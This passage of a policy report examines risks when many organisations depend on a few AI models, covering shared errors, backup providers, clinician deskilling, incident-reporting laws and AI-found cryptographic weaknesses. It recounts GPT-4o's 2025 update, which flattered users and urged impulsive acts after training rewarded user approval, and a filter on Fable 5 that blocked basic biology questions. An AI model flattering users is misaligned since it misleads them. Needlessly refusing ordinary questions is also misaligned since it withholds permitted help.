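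Some people worry that applicants would lose control over their prospects, because practice and better applications may not help if the same score follows them everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would detect real improvement, and that using different algorithms favors people with the time and money to apply widely. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who applied to one if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used the same model. Others worry that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. Averaging the scores of several algorithms would make gaming less worthwhile.

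Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Many independent judges who make different mistakes can together identify good candidates better than one judge can. Hedden and Raghavan reply partly that the judges were never independent, since people share prejudices and algorithms share data. That is a fair reply to anyone who overstates the benefits of variety, but it also means that a ministry that buys from two AI companies to get two opinions may have paid for the same opinion twice.

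They are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system stops exploring. If a recruitment site shows everyone the same "best" candidates, nobody finds out when a lower-ranked candidate is better. In their simulations, separate groups that each learned from their own experience identified the best option more often than one group that shared everything. They add that real platforms reduce this problem by deliberately trying uncertain options, and that users who ignore the recommendations also help.

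These objections all concern how well a shared algorithm works in normal use. The comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants, concerns sudden, widespread failure. Hedden and Raghavan mention it only to warn against relying on a quick analogy. But for a country that depends on a few AI models, a sudden common fault may matter more than slightly worse hiring. The findings on inherited weaknesses and misleading information are relevant to that risk, while the arguments about job markets give little reason to think it is smaller.

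### What reduces shared errors

Changing suppliers is the obvious remedy, and Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested it in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage clients' savings. He first worked out how many independent decision-makers a large number of such agents amounts to:

1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

Here *H* is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the model providers on a scale from 0 to 1, *ρ* is the share of the models' views common to all providers, and *h* is the share of an agent's view that reflects its client's circumstances. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. With *ρ* at 0.48 and *h* at 0.4, millions of agents are equivalent to about two independent investors. They would be equivalent to only 3.5 even if the market were split among countless tiny providers.

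Spreading clients across more providers barely changed the worst sell-offs, making them 0.2% larger. The sell-offs happened mainly because the agents followed similar automatic rules at the same moment, such as selling when prices became volatile. Kohli then varied the rules between clients, spread trades over several days and added a brake on the agents' total trading. Together these measures made the worst sell-offs 63% smaller at no measurable cost to the clients. Adding random noise to the agents' views made the sell-offs worse.

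This is one researcher's simulation, and its figures depend on his assumptions. It also measured the damage from acting together, not whether the models' mistakes became less alike. The finding still makes sense outside finance. If every hospital's software is set to reject a form in the same circumstances, changing the model behind it may make little difference. Having more providers does protect against a failure at one of them. Kohli estimates that a single compromised provider would do almost six times as much damage in today's concentrated market as in a diversified one.

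Other remedies try to make the models themselves differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically how to train several models that rarely all fail the same person. One way is to train each model on separate data. If each model had a one in five chance of failing a given applicant, three trained this way would all fail that person only 0.8% of the time, but they would need three times as much data. The paper proves that some training methods can get a similar benefit by running repeatedly on the same data, as long as the mistakes come from chance in the training process.

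Repeated training can't help people who are missing from the data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population and a company collects records on 1,000 people at random, there is a 37% chance that the records include no one from the group. Every model trained on those records may then reject the group's members. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%.

An organisation could also combine several models into one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates and found that firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate assessments. Firms using their own assessments did almost as well, and firms sharing a single ordinary algorithm did noticeably worse. Averaging worked because the simulated assessments had independent errors, which real models don't. Everyone using the combined system would also depend on whoever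 ran it.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's maker and technical design are poor guides to whether it will fail independently of other models, and that auditors should compare how models behave and check the results against real failures. Some methods already choose combinations of models by how different their errors are on a given task. For a buyer, this is more useful advice than choosing models from two companies.

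### From test questions to working services

These are laboratory results, except for Spiro's work on human forecasters. The largest studies used multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark, but writing a hospital letter or deciding a claim doesn't involve choosing from a list of options. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both name this as a limitation. Many of the models they tested have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the measured rates may be out of date even if the trend has continued.

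A service's mistakes also depend on how it uses the model and what data it supplies. Two hospitals that use the same model may make different mistakes because they give it different instructions and have different checks on the letters it writes. Two ministries may make the same mistakes with different models if both rely on the same faulty address register. Testing only the models would overstate the risk that the hospitals fail together and understate it for the ministries.

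In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report backed by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and adding data from real use as exposure grows. They also warn of "conformity bias", in which AI agents that work together reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. An office with two models could estimate how often both make the same mistake by having people review a random sample of the cases where the models agree. The sample would have to be large, because if both models were wrong in 0.5% of those cases, a reviewer who checked 1,000 would find only about five errors.

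## What could take over if a shared AI model failed?

An organisation that loses its AI model can switch to a second provider, run an open-weight model on its own machines, go back to older software, or have people do the work. Hardly anyone has published a test of these options at full load. Estonia could suspend its flawed ID cards in 2017 because Mobile-ID was already running and the cards' chips supported a second algorithm. Nobody knows how many AI users have a similar backup ready.

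A fallback helps only if it survives whatever stopped the main model, it can do enough of that model's work, and people can switch to it before the delay does real harm. Unless people test it beforehand, they won't know whether it meets these conditions until they need it.

### If every customer switches at once

Suppose one provider handles 40 of every 100 requests to AI models, and its rivals handle the other 60 and could take on 20% more. If the first provider fails, the rivals can serve 60 × 1.2 = 72 requests, and the other 28 get no answer. To serve all 100, the rivals would need two thirds more capacity than they normally use.

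The rivals would probably serve their existing customers first, which would leave room for 12 of the failed provider's 40 requests. The other 28, or 70%, would fail, and a backup contract would help only the customers near the front of the queue. Software that automatically repeats failed requests would make the queue longer.

If each provider can handle 20% more work than it normally does, rivals can fully replace a failed provider only if it has no more than a sixth of the market. Six of seven equal providers could cover for the seventh. With three equal providers, the remaining two could cover for the third only if each could handle 50% more work than normal.

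No major provider appears to publish how much spare capacity it keeps, but indirect evidence suggests that it isn't much. A company with many idle machines would have had little reason to rent a whole data centre from a competitor, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. Spare capacity also changes by the hour, since machines that are idle at night in California can serve a hospital in Tartu in the morning. Providers could make more room by limiting free accounts or answering with a smaller model, so some of the 28 might get a worse answer instead of none.

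If a shared AI model failed, the companies still operating would have to choose whose requests to serve. In 2017, Estonian officials gave doctors and judges priority for new certificates, but AI companies might not put a hospital ahead of an advertising agency with a bigger contract.

### A second provider

A second provider protects against a fault inside the first company or an order aimed at it, but less well against a fault in something both companies use, such as a cloud service. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern about hardware. Most of the leading models run on Nvidia's chips, so one flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable models from several companies. The post gives no example of this happening, but the 2017 flaw in Infineon's library is a close parallel.

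In a post, prue cites as a precedent the US Defense Department's rule, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component, and proposes that government agencies similarly spread their AI across different makers' chips. The Defense Department's rule protects the supply if one plant burns down, but not against a design mistake, which both plants would reproduce. Chips with different designs are unlikely to share a mistake, but TSMC makes Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's, so customers could lose all three sources if its factories stopped.

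If a shared model fails by giving wrong answers rather than by going offline, switching to a second provider may not help much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Switching to another AI provider can take seconds or months. Software that already splits its requests between two providers only has to change the proportions. An organisation that has never used the second provider needs a contract, a security review, new instructions for the model and tests of its answers. The Pentagon had not finished leaving Anthropic after more than three months. A hospital that rents its letter-writing software can't do any of this itself, so it depends on the software firm having done it.

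Form3, a British company that processes payments for banks, has something close to the fastest arrangement. It runs its services on several companies' clouds at the same time, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Engineers call this active-active. Because each cloud does real work every day, the fallback is constantly tested and nobody has to start it up. This description comes from Form3's chief legal officer and concerns clouds, not AI models. The approach is harder with models because, while two clouds running the same program should give the same result, two models given the same instruction often don't.

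### Running a model in-house, or going back to older software

An organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it through a provider's outage, a contract dispute or an export order, because nobody can remotely withdraw the file. It would still lose the model if its own server room burned down. The best open-weight models are somewhat behind the leading models, but good enough for many routine jobs.

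The harder problem is handling the load, because the organisation needs enough machines for its busiest hour, and most of them would sit idle the rest of the time. If it buys enough for only a tenth of its normal use, it has to decide beforehand which tenth to keep running. If it waits until the outage to rent machines, it competes with everyone else trying to do the same. Switching might take minutes if the backup model is already running, but would take weeks or longer if the organisation still had to buy servers.

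The post by prue suggests that governments use small, specialised models for particular tasks alongside the big general ones. The small models would also make a better fallback than a large model kept in reserve, because staff would use them all the time and notice if they stopped working properly.

The easiest older software to return to is the provider's previous model. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June, for example, still had Opus 4.8. This works when the problem affects only one model, but not when the whole company is offline.

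Software without AI, such as letter templates, keyword search or fixed rules for sorting complaints, doesn't depend on the model companies or their chips, and it can handle a heavy load on ordinary machines. But it does less than AI. For example, a template can't turn a doctor's dictation into a letter, so somebody has to type it. Someone also has to keep paying for the old program and fixing its security flaws, or after a few years it may no longer open the hospital's current records.

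### Enough people, with enough practice

People don't depend on a data centre, so they are the fallback most likely to survive whatever caused the AI to fail, but there may be too few of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish breast screening trial of almost 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and had 44% less reading to do. If a screening service cut its staff to match and then lost the AI, the remaining radiologists would have about 79% more reading to do.

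Delay is also a fallback for work that can wait. A screening service could postpone its reading for a few days with little harm, but an ambulance dispatcher can't wait.

The people who remain may also have lost some of their skill. The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland where doctors perform colonoscopies, examining the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors did some examinations with it and some without.

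*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

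Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that if a cyberattack suddenly made AI unavailable, health professionals used to it might perform worse than they originally did.

### Had the doctors really got worse?

The study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and adenomas are much rarer in people under 60. The researchers adjusted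 for age and sex and still found a clear drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. AI should have raised the detection rate, but doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed that made adenomas harder to find.

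Between the two periods, the number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, and the share of patients with an adenoma fell by about as much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the first fall was not statistically significant, and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly either. This is a common objection to the view that the doctors lost skill, but it is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas per examination varies more between patients, so the same fall is harder to distinguish from chance. Detection of advanced growths held steady, but there were only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to say much.

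Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might instead have changed their habits. Whether they lost skill or changed habits makes little difference on the first day after a hospital's AI stops, but it affects how quickly the doctors recover.

A Norwegian trial helps answer that question. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes in the table, not the levels, are comparable between countries.

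| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after getting used to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the Norwegian researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. Their results for experienced doctors are consistent with a modest loss, but not one as large as the central Polish estimate. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

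The two trials may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI has gone, and the Norwegian trial is the best evidence that it does. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. An outage looks more like the Polish situation, because it affects people who were using the AI until it failed.

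Other studies of colonoscopy also found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and co-authors in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors may improve over that long for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when they worked independently, but the study had only six doctors. Sánchez's October 2026 review treats the Polish result as an early signal, not an established effect, which seems right.

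### What experiments on other tasks found

Laboratory experiments have better controls but easier tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI help with their first 12 problems. After losing it, they solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had help. The first experiment used fractions, and people who couldn't do them could have got through the early problems by copying the AI's answers, so the researchers designed a second experiment to address this.

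*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles after removing their access to AI. Those who had asked the AI for help got 3.42 right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have been more likely to do so. People's scores while using AI also overestimated how well they would do alone.

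A third group of experimenters found no loss of skill in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026). Players did better at a board game with AI help, and afterwards they played about as well on their own as people who had never had it. But those who had scored highest with the AI tended to score lower without it. The assisted players also rated their unaided play more highly than the unassisted players rated theirs. Players who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better on their own than people who had never used it, though they may have been keener players to begin with. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise concludes that the loss depends on how people use the assistant. Feedback that made users think about their own reasoning led them to hand work to the assistant less often.

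Most of these participants were learning a new task, so the results apply more to trainees than to doctors with decades of practice. They do suggest that a manager can't tell from staff's current output or confidence whether they could cope without AI, so someone has to switch it off and measure their performance.

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for that reason. The trial required the Polish doctors to have AI-free days throughout, yet their detection rate on those days fell. If the result is real, time without the AI isn't enough by itself. Doctors might learn more if they examined a patient unaided and the AI then checked the recording, which would also protect the patient.

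### What the rules require

Finance has the most detailed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and test the plan. These rules would normally cover an AI model that a bank rents for credit decisions, because the law treats any outside company that supplies software, data analysis or cloud computing as a technology provider, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The firm has these duties whether or not regulators have designated the supplier as critical.

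An exit strategy is designed for leaving a supplier in an orderly way over months, so it is little help if the supplier suddenly switches off a model. A bank needs a continuity plan for a sudden shutdown, and DORA also requires it to have and test one.

DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, after considering how many firms relied on each supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists several, including IBM, Bloomberg and Orange. That first list included Microsoft and Google, which sell access to AI models through their clouds, but no company that mainly develops them.

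Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", with rules that date from January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains that these rules bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, came under the regime on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added Form3, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline and Broadridge. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine. Designated companies have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators. The rules cover only particular services, and it is unclear whether these include the AI models that Google and Microsoft sell.

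So in both places a bank must plan for the loss of its AI model, but nobody directly checks whether a specialist model company could keep its service running. This matters because banks know little about the AI they rent. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers were involved in 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Among respondents, 24% had deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI, compared with 77% for systems built in-house (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Most relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

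The trade body techUK argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and a choice of suppliers. Its members sell that technology, but the argument is reasonable. It depends on firms being able to switch suppliers, though, and a firm that doesn't understand its current system will struggle to tell whether another one could replace it.

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the authorities' approach to AI was exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. The Bank of England replied in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that a consortium it had set up with the Financial Conduct Authority was working on risks including concentration among model providers.

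In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other countries, named dependence on a few outside suppliers as one of four main AI vulnerabilities. A year later it proposed indicators for monitoring that dependence, but its recommendations are not binding.

The rules are weaker outside finance. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many hospitals and public bodies to plan for keeping their services going, but it doesn't spell out exit strategies the way DORA does. Schools and small firms that supply software to hospitals usually have no such duty.

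### What a spare costs

A fallback that can carry the full load is expensive because it mostly sits idle. If two suppliers must each be able to do all the work, the organisation pays for 200% of the capacity it needs. With three suppliers, each needs capacity for half the work, so the total falls to 150%, and with four it is about 133%. A second provider can look almost free if the contract charges per request, but such a contract usually doesn't reserve any capacity, so in a large outage the customer may be among the 28 left without service.

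Staff also need to maintain the backup by checking that it still gives acceptable answers each time the main model or its instructions change. Practising without AI would add work too. If radiologists with the workload savings seen in the Swedish trial read without AI one day in ten, their total workload would rise by about 8%.

Using more suppliers also creates more places where data can leak. If each supplier independently has a 2% chance of a leak in any year, a hospital that sends its dictation to four of them has a nearly 8% chance of at least one leak that year. It could reduce this risk by sending the backup suppliers only invented or anonymised cases until it needs them, but then it would not have tested them on real work before relying on them.

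Overseeing critical suppliers also costs money, and UK regulators have asked for views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover that cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

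## How would a flaw in a widely used AI model be reported and repaired?

A hospital can switch to a backup only if it knows that its main AI model has gone wrong. An outage is obvious, but people may not notice when a model keeps answering and its answers get worse. Someone has to spot the fault, warn the organisations that depend on the model, decide whether to keep it running, repair it and show that the repair worked. AI companies have fixed some faults within days of finding them, but finding them has taken longer. The main incident-reporting laws require reports to governments, not to the hospitals, banks and ministries that use the model.

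### Two faults in 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

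Developers train chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. It had also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of a user. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

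OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. That trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because people who enjoy flattery rate it highly. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

Three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers from early August 2025, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until around the start of September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses more often than it should have. Many users complained, and Anthropic admitted that its own staff had missed the problems for too long. Anthropic's *Model output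 quality* (2025) records that the company had found the causes and put countermeasures in place by 12 September, and closed the incident on 17 September.

OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the fault in GPT-4o and two more to remove it. Anthropic needed roughly four weeks to start investigating the faults in Claude and another week or two to repair them. The GPT-4o fault was easier to see because it affected the model's whole manner, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Claude's faults were intermittent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that commentators also pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms. Using several makers' chips protects Anthropic if one supplier fails, but it also means that two customers can send the same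 request and only one of them gets a bad answer.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users complained for about two months before Anthropic confirmed in April that they were right. Willison (2026) explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models were fine, but the software around them had three faults. One came from a change on 26 March that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. A hospital's own letter-writing software could develop a similar fault without the model's provider noticing.

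In all three cases, people were reading the answers and could complain. An office that uses a model to screen benefit claims might have no such readers. Suppose it handles 100 claims a day and the model starts wrongly refusing 2% of them instead of 1%. Staff used to complaints from refused claimants would probably not notice one more wrong refusal a day, so they would have to check a sample of decisions regularly to find the problem.

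### Who hears about a fault

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Brookings, they must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says these incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law uses that term only for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

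From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must the developer warn organisations that use the model? |
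|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | The state | No |
| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No, but companies that build on the model must get up-to-date technical documentation |

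The laws also differ in what counts as an incident, so the shortest deadline isn't necessarily the most useful. The EU's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a model that wrongly refused benefits to one ethnic group might qualify. That case would be hard to fit into California's definition, and neither of the 2025 faults would clearly have counted there. The EU's rules on certificate companies had a similar gap in 2017, because nobody was known to have exploited the chip flaw.

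California collects some earlier warnings. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, according to the law's text, published by the law firm Sidley. But these summaries are confidential, and the state's public-records law does not cover the incident reports either, as CalMatters notes. Officials may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. A hospital would learn of the fault only if one of them chose to tell it.

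Keeping a fault secret makes sense if attackers could exploit it, because a warning to every customer would also reach the attackers. The case for secrecy is much weaker when a model has started to make more mistakes. If a model puts the wrong dose in a hospital letter, attackers can't exploit the error, and the hospital needs to know at once.

Members of the public, including hospitals, may also report incidents to the Californian office, according to the law's reporting section as published by CounselStack. Banks in the EU are better placed than hospitals to learn of problems because DORA requires their contracts to include notice duties. A supplier that supports a critical function must tell the bank about anything that could seriously affect the service.

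Most other customers depend on what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Anthropic posted its progress on a public status page, but the hospital's supplier might read the page without telling the hospital. Estonia's suppliers likewise gave the country no usable warning in 2017.

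### Who decides whether to keep the model running

The provider usually decides whether a flawed model stays in service while it is being repaired. OpenAI left the flattering version of GPT-4o running over the weekend and while it prepared the rollback, and Anthropic kept Claude running while it looked for the model's faults. In both cases a shutdown would probably have done more harm than the faults did. But some users faced more risk than others. Flattery that is only a nuisance to someone writing a wedding speech is dangerous to someone in a mental health crisis, and OpenAI admitted that it had not focused enough on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

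Governments can intervene in whether a model stays available. The US government's export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In Estonia in 2017, ministers who answered to cardholders as voters decided to suspend the ID cards' certificates. AI companies answer to customers, most of whom can leave but have no vote on whether a model is withdrawn.

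### Why hosted models are easy to change and downloaded ones are not

A hosted model runs only in data centres that the provider controls, so the provider can replace it for everyone, and customers usually don't have to do anything. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas Estonia needed five months to renew its ID cards because each owner had to take part.

A provider can spread a fault as quickly as a repair, so some let business customers stay on a version that is identified by its date and doesn't change. Those customers avoid unexpected changes, but if their version has a fault, the fault remains until they switch to another version.

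A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had one because its fault was only a few days old. The Estonian chips had their flaw from the start, and a model could similarly have a weakness that goes back several generations. The provider would then have to retrain the model or add a filter around it, both of which take longer than a rollback and can cause new problems. When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with an added filter, some users found that it blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

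A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Once the file is published, anyone can copy it, alter it, build it into a product or train another model on its answers. The developer can publish a corrected file, but it has no list of the people who have the old one. The Marketing AI Institute quotes Paul Roetzer making this point about the GPT-4o episode: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

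Suppose 10,000 organisations run a flawed open model, and each month a fifth of those still using it replace it. After a year, about 690 would still be using the flawed model. Estonia could suspend ID cards already in people's wallets because websites checked them with the issuer. An open model runs without such a check, so its developer can't suspend copies already in use, but this also makes it a good fallback.

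### Why each user has to test the repaired model again

Training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, so no single part of the model contains a habit such as flattery. Changing those numbers to remove one habit can alter others. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users combined several changes that each looked good alone but went wrong together.

The provider can test a new version on general tasks, but not on one hospital's dictation with that hospital's instructions and templates, so the hospital would need to do this itself. Detecting a small change takes a lot of reading. Suppose 1% of the hospital's letters contained a serious mistake with the old version and 2% do with the new one. If staff read 200 letters from each version, they would expect to find two bad letters from the old one and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.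 To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, they would need to read about 2,300 letters from each version. At three minutes a letter, that is nearly six weeks of work for one person.

Every other organisation that uses the model would have to do the same for its own task. Estonia had this problem in 2017, when the banks were ready for the updated cards before parts of the health sector were. A repair that takes a provider one day could therefore take months to complete across a country.

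### What the faulty version leaves behind

Restoring a good model does not correct what the faulty one wrote. If a hospital produced 300 letters every working day during five weeks of intermittent faults, it would have 7,500 letters that might contain errors. Even if only 75 were affected, staff could not tell which without rereading them all, unless the provider had recorded which requests went wrong and was willing to share the record. Estonia's signed contracts came with such a record, in the dated reply saved with each signature.

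The main evidence that a model is trustworthy again comes from the company that repaired it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published explanations of what went wrong, and OpenAI was unusually frank about ignoring its own testers. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. These accounts are useful, but customers have few ways of checking them. Claude Code's faults in 2026 came only months after Anthropic said it was changing its processes to prevent a repeat of the 2025 faults. The new faults were in different software, so they don't show that the changes failed, but users again noticed them before the company did.

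### The weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

The most serious flaw that AI companies have had to report so far was in part of the internet's cryptography, not in their models. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered the weaknesses, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every product that uses the algorithm, however carefully its maker built it. By contrast, the 2017 flaw was in one company's software library, so other makers' RSA keys were safe.

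The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described how its Mythos Preview model had weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither result affected a system in use.

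The public heard about the new weaknesses in a confusing order. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published separate research describing a theoretical attack on cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. On Wednesday the US National Security Agency (NSA), citing private disclosures by AI companies, urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to that kind of cryptography. Another official statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. On Saturday the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements to calm people.

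Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed part of this account. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He expected only states to be able to exploit it and saw no immediate threat. The agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. The companies also say that the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses.

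Nobody in authority has confirmed which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects outsiders' attempts to work this out. Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing, advised people to assume as a precaution that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, which does not mean that both are broken. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and the longer P-384 curve might do as a stopgap. According to the cryptocurrency news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048.

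Withholding the details gives defenders time, but perhaps not much. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third laboratory, or a foreign government, could well do the same. In 2017 Lange and Bernstein worked out an attack on the Estonian chips in three days from only a summary. Secrecy also makes it harder for everyone else to decide what to replace first.

### What it means for Estonia's ID cards

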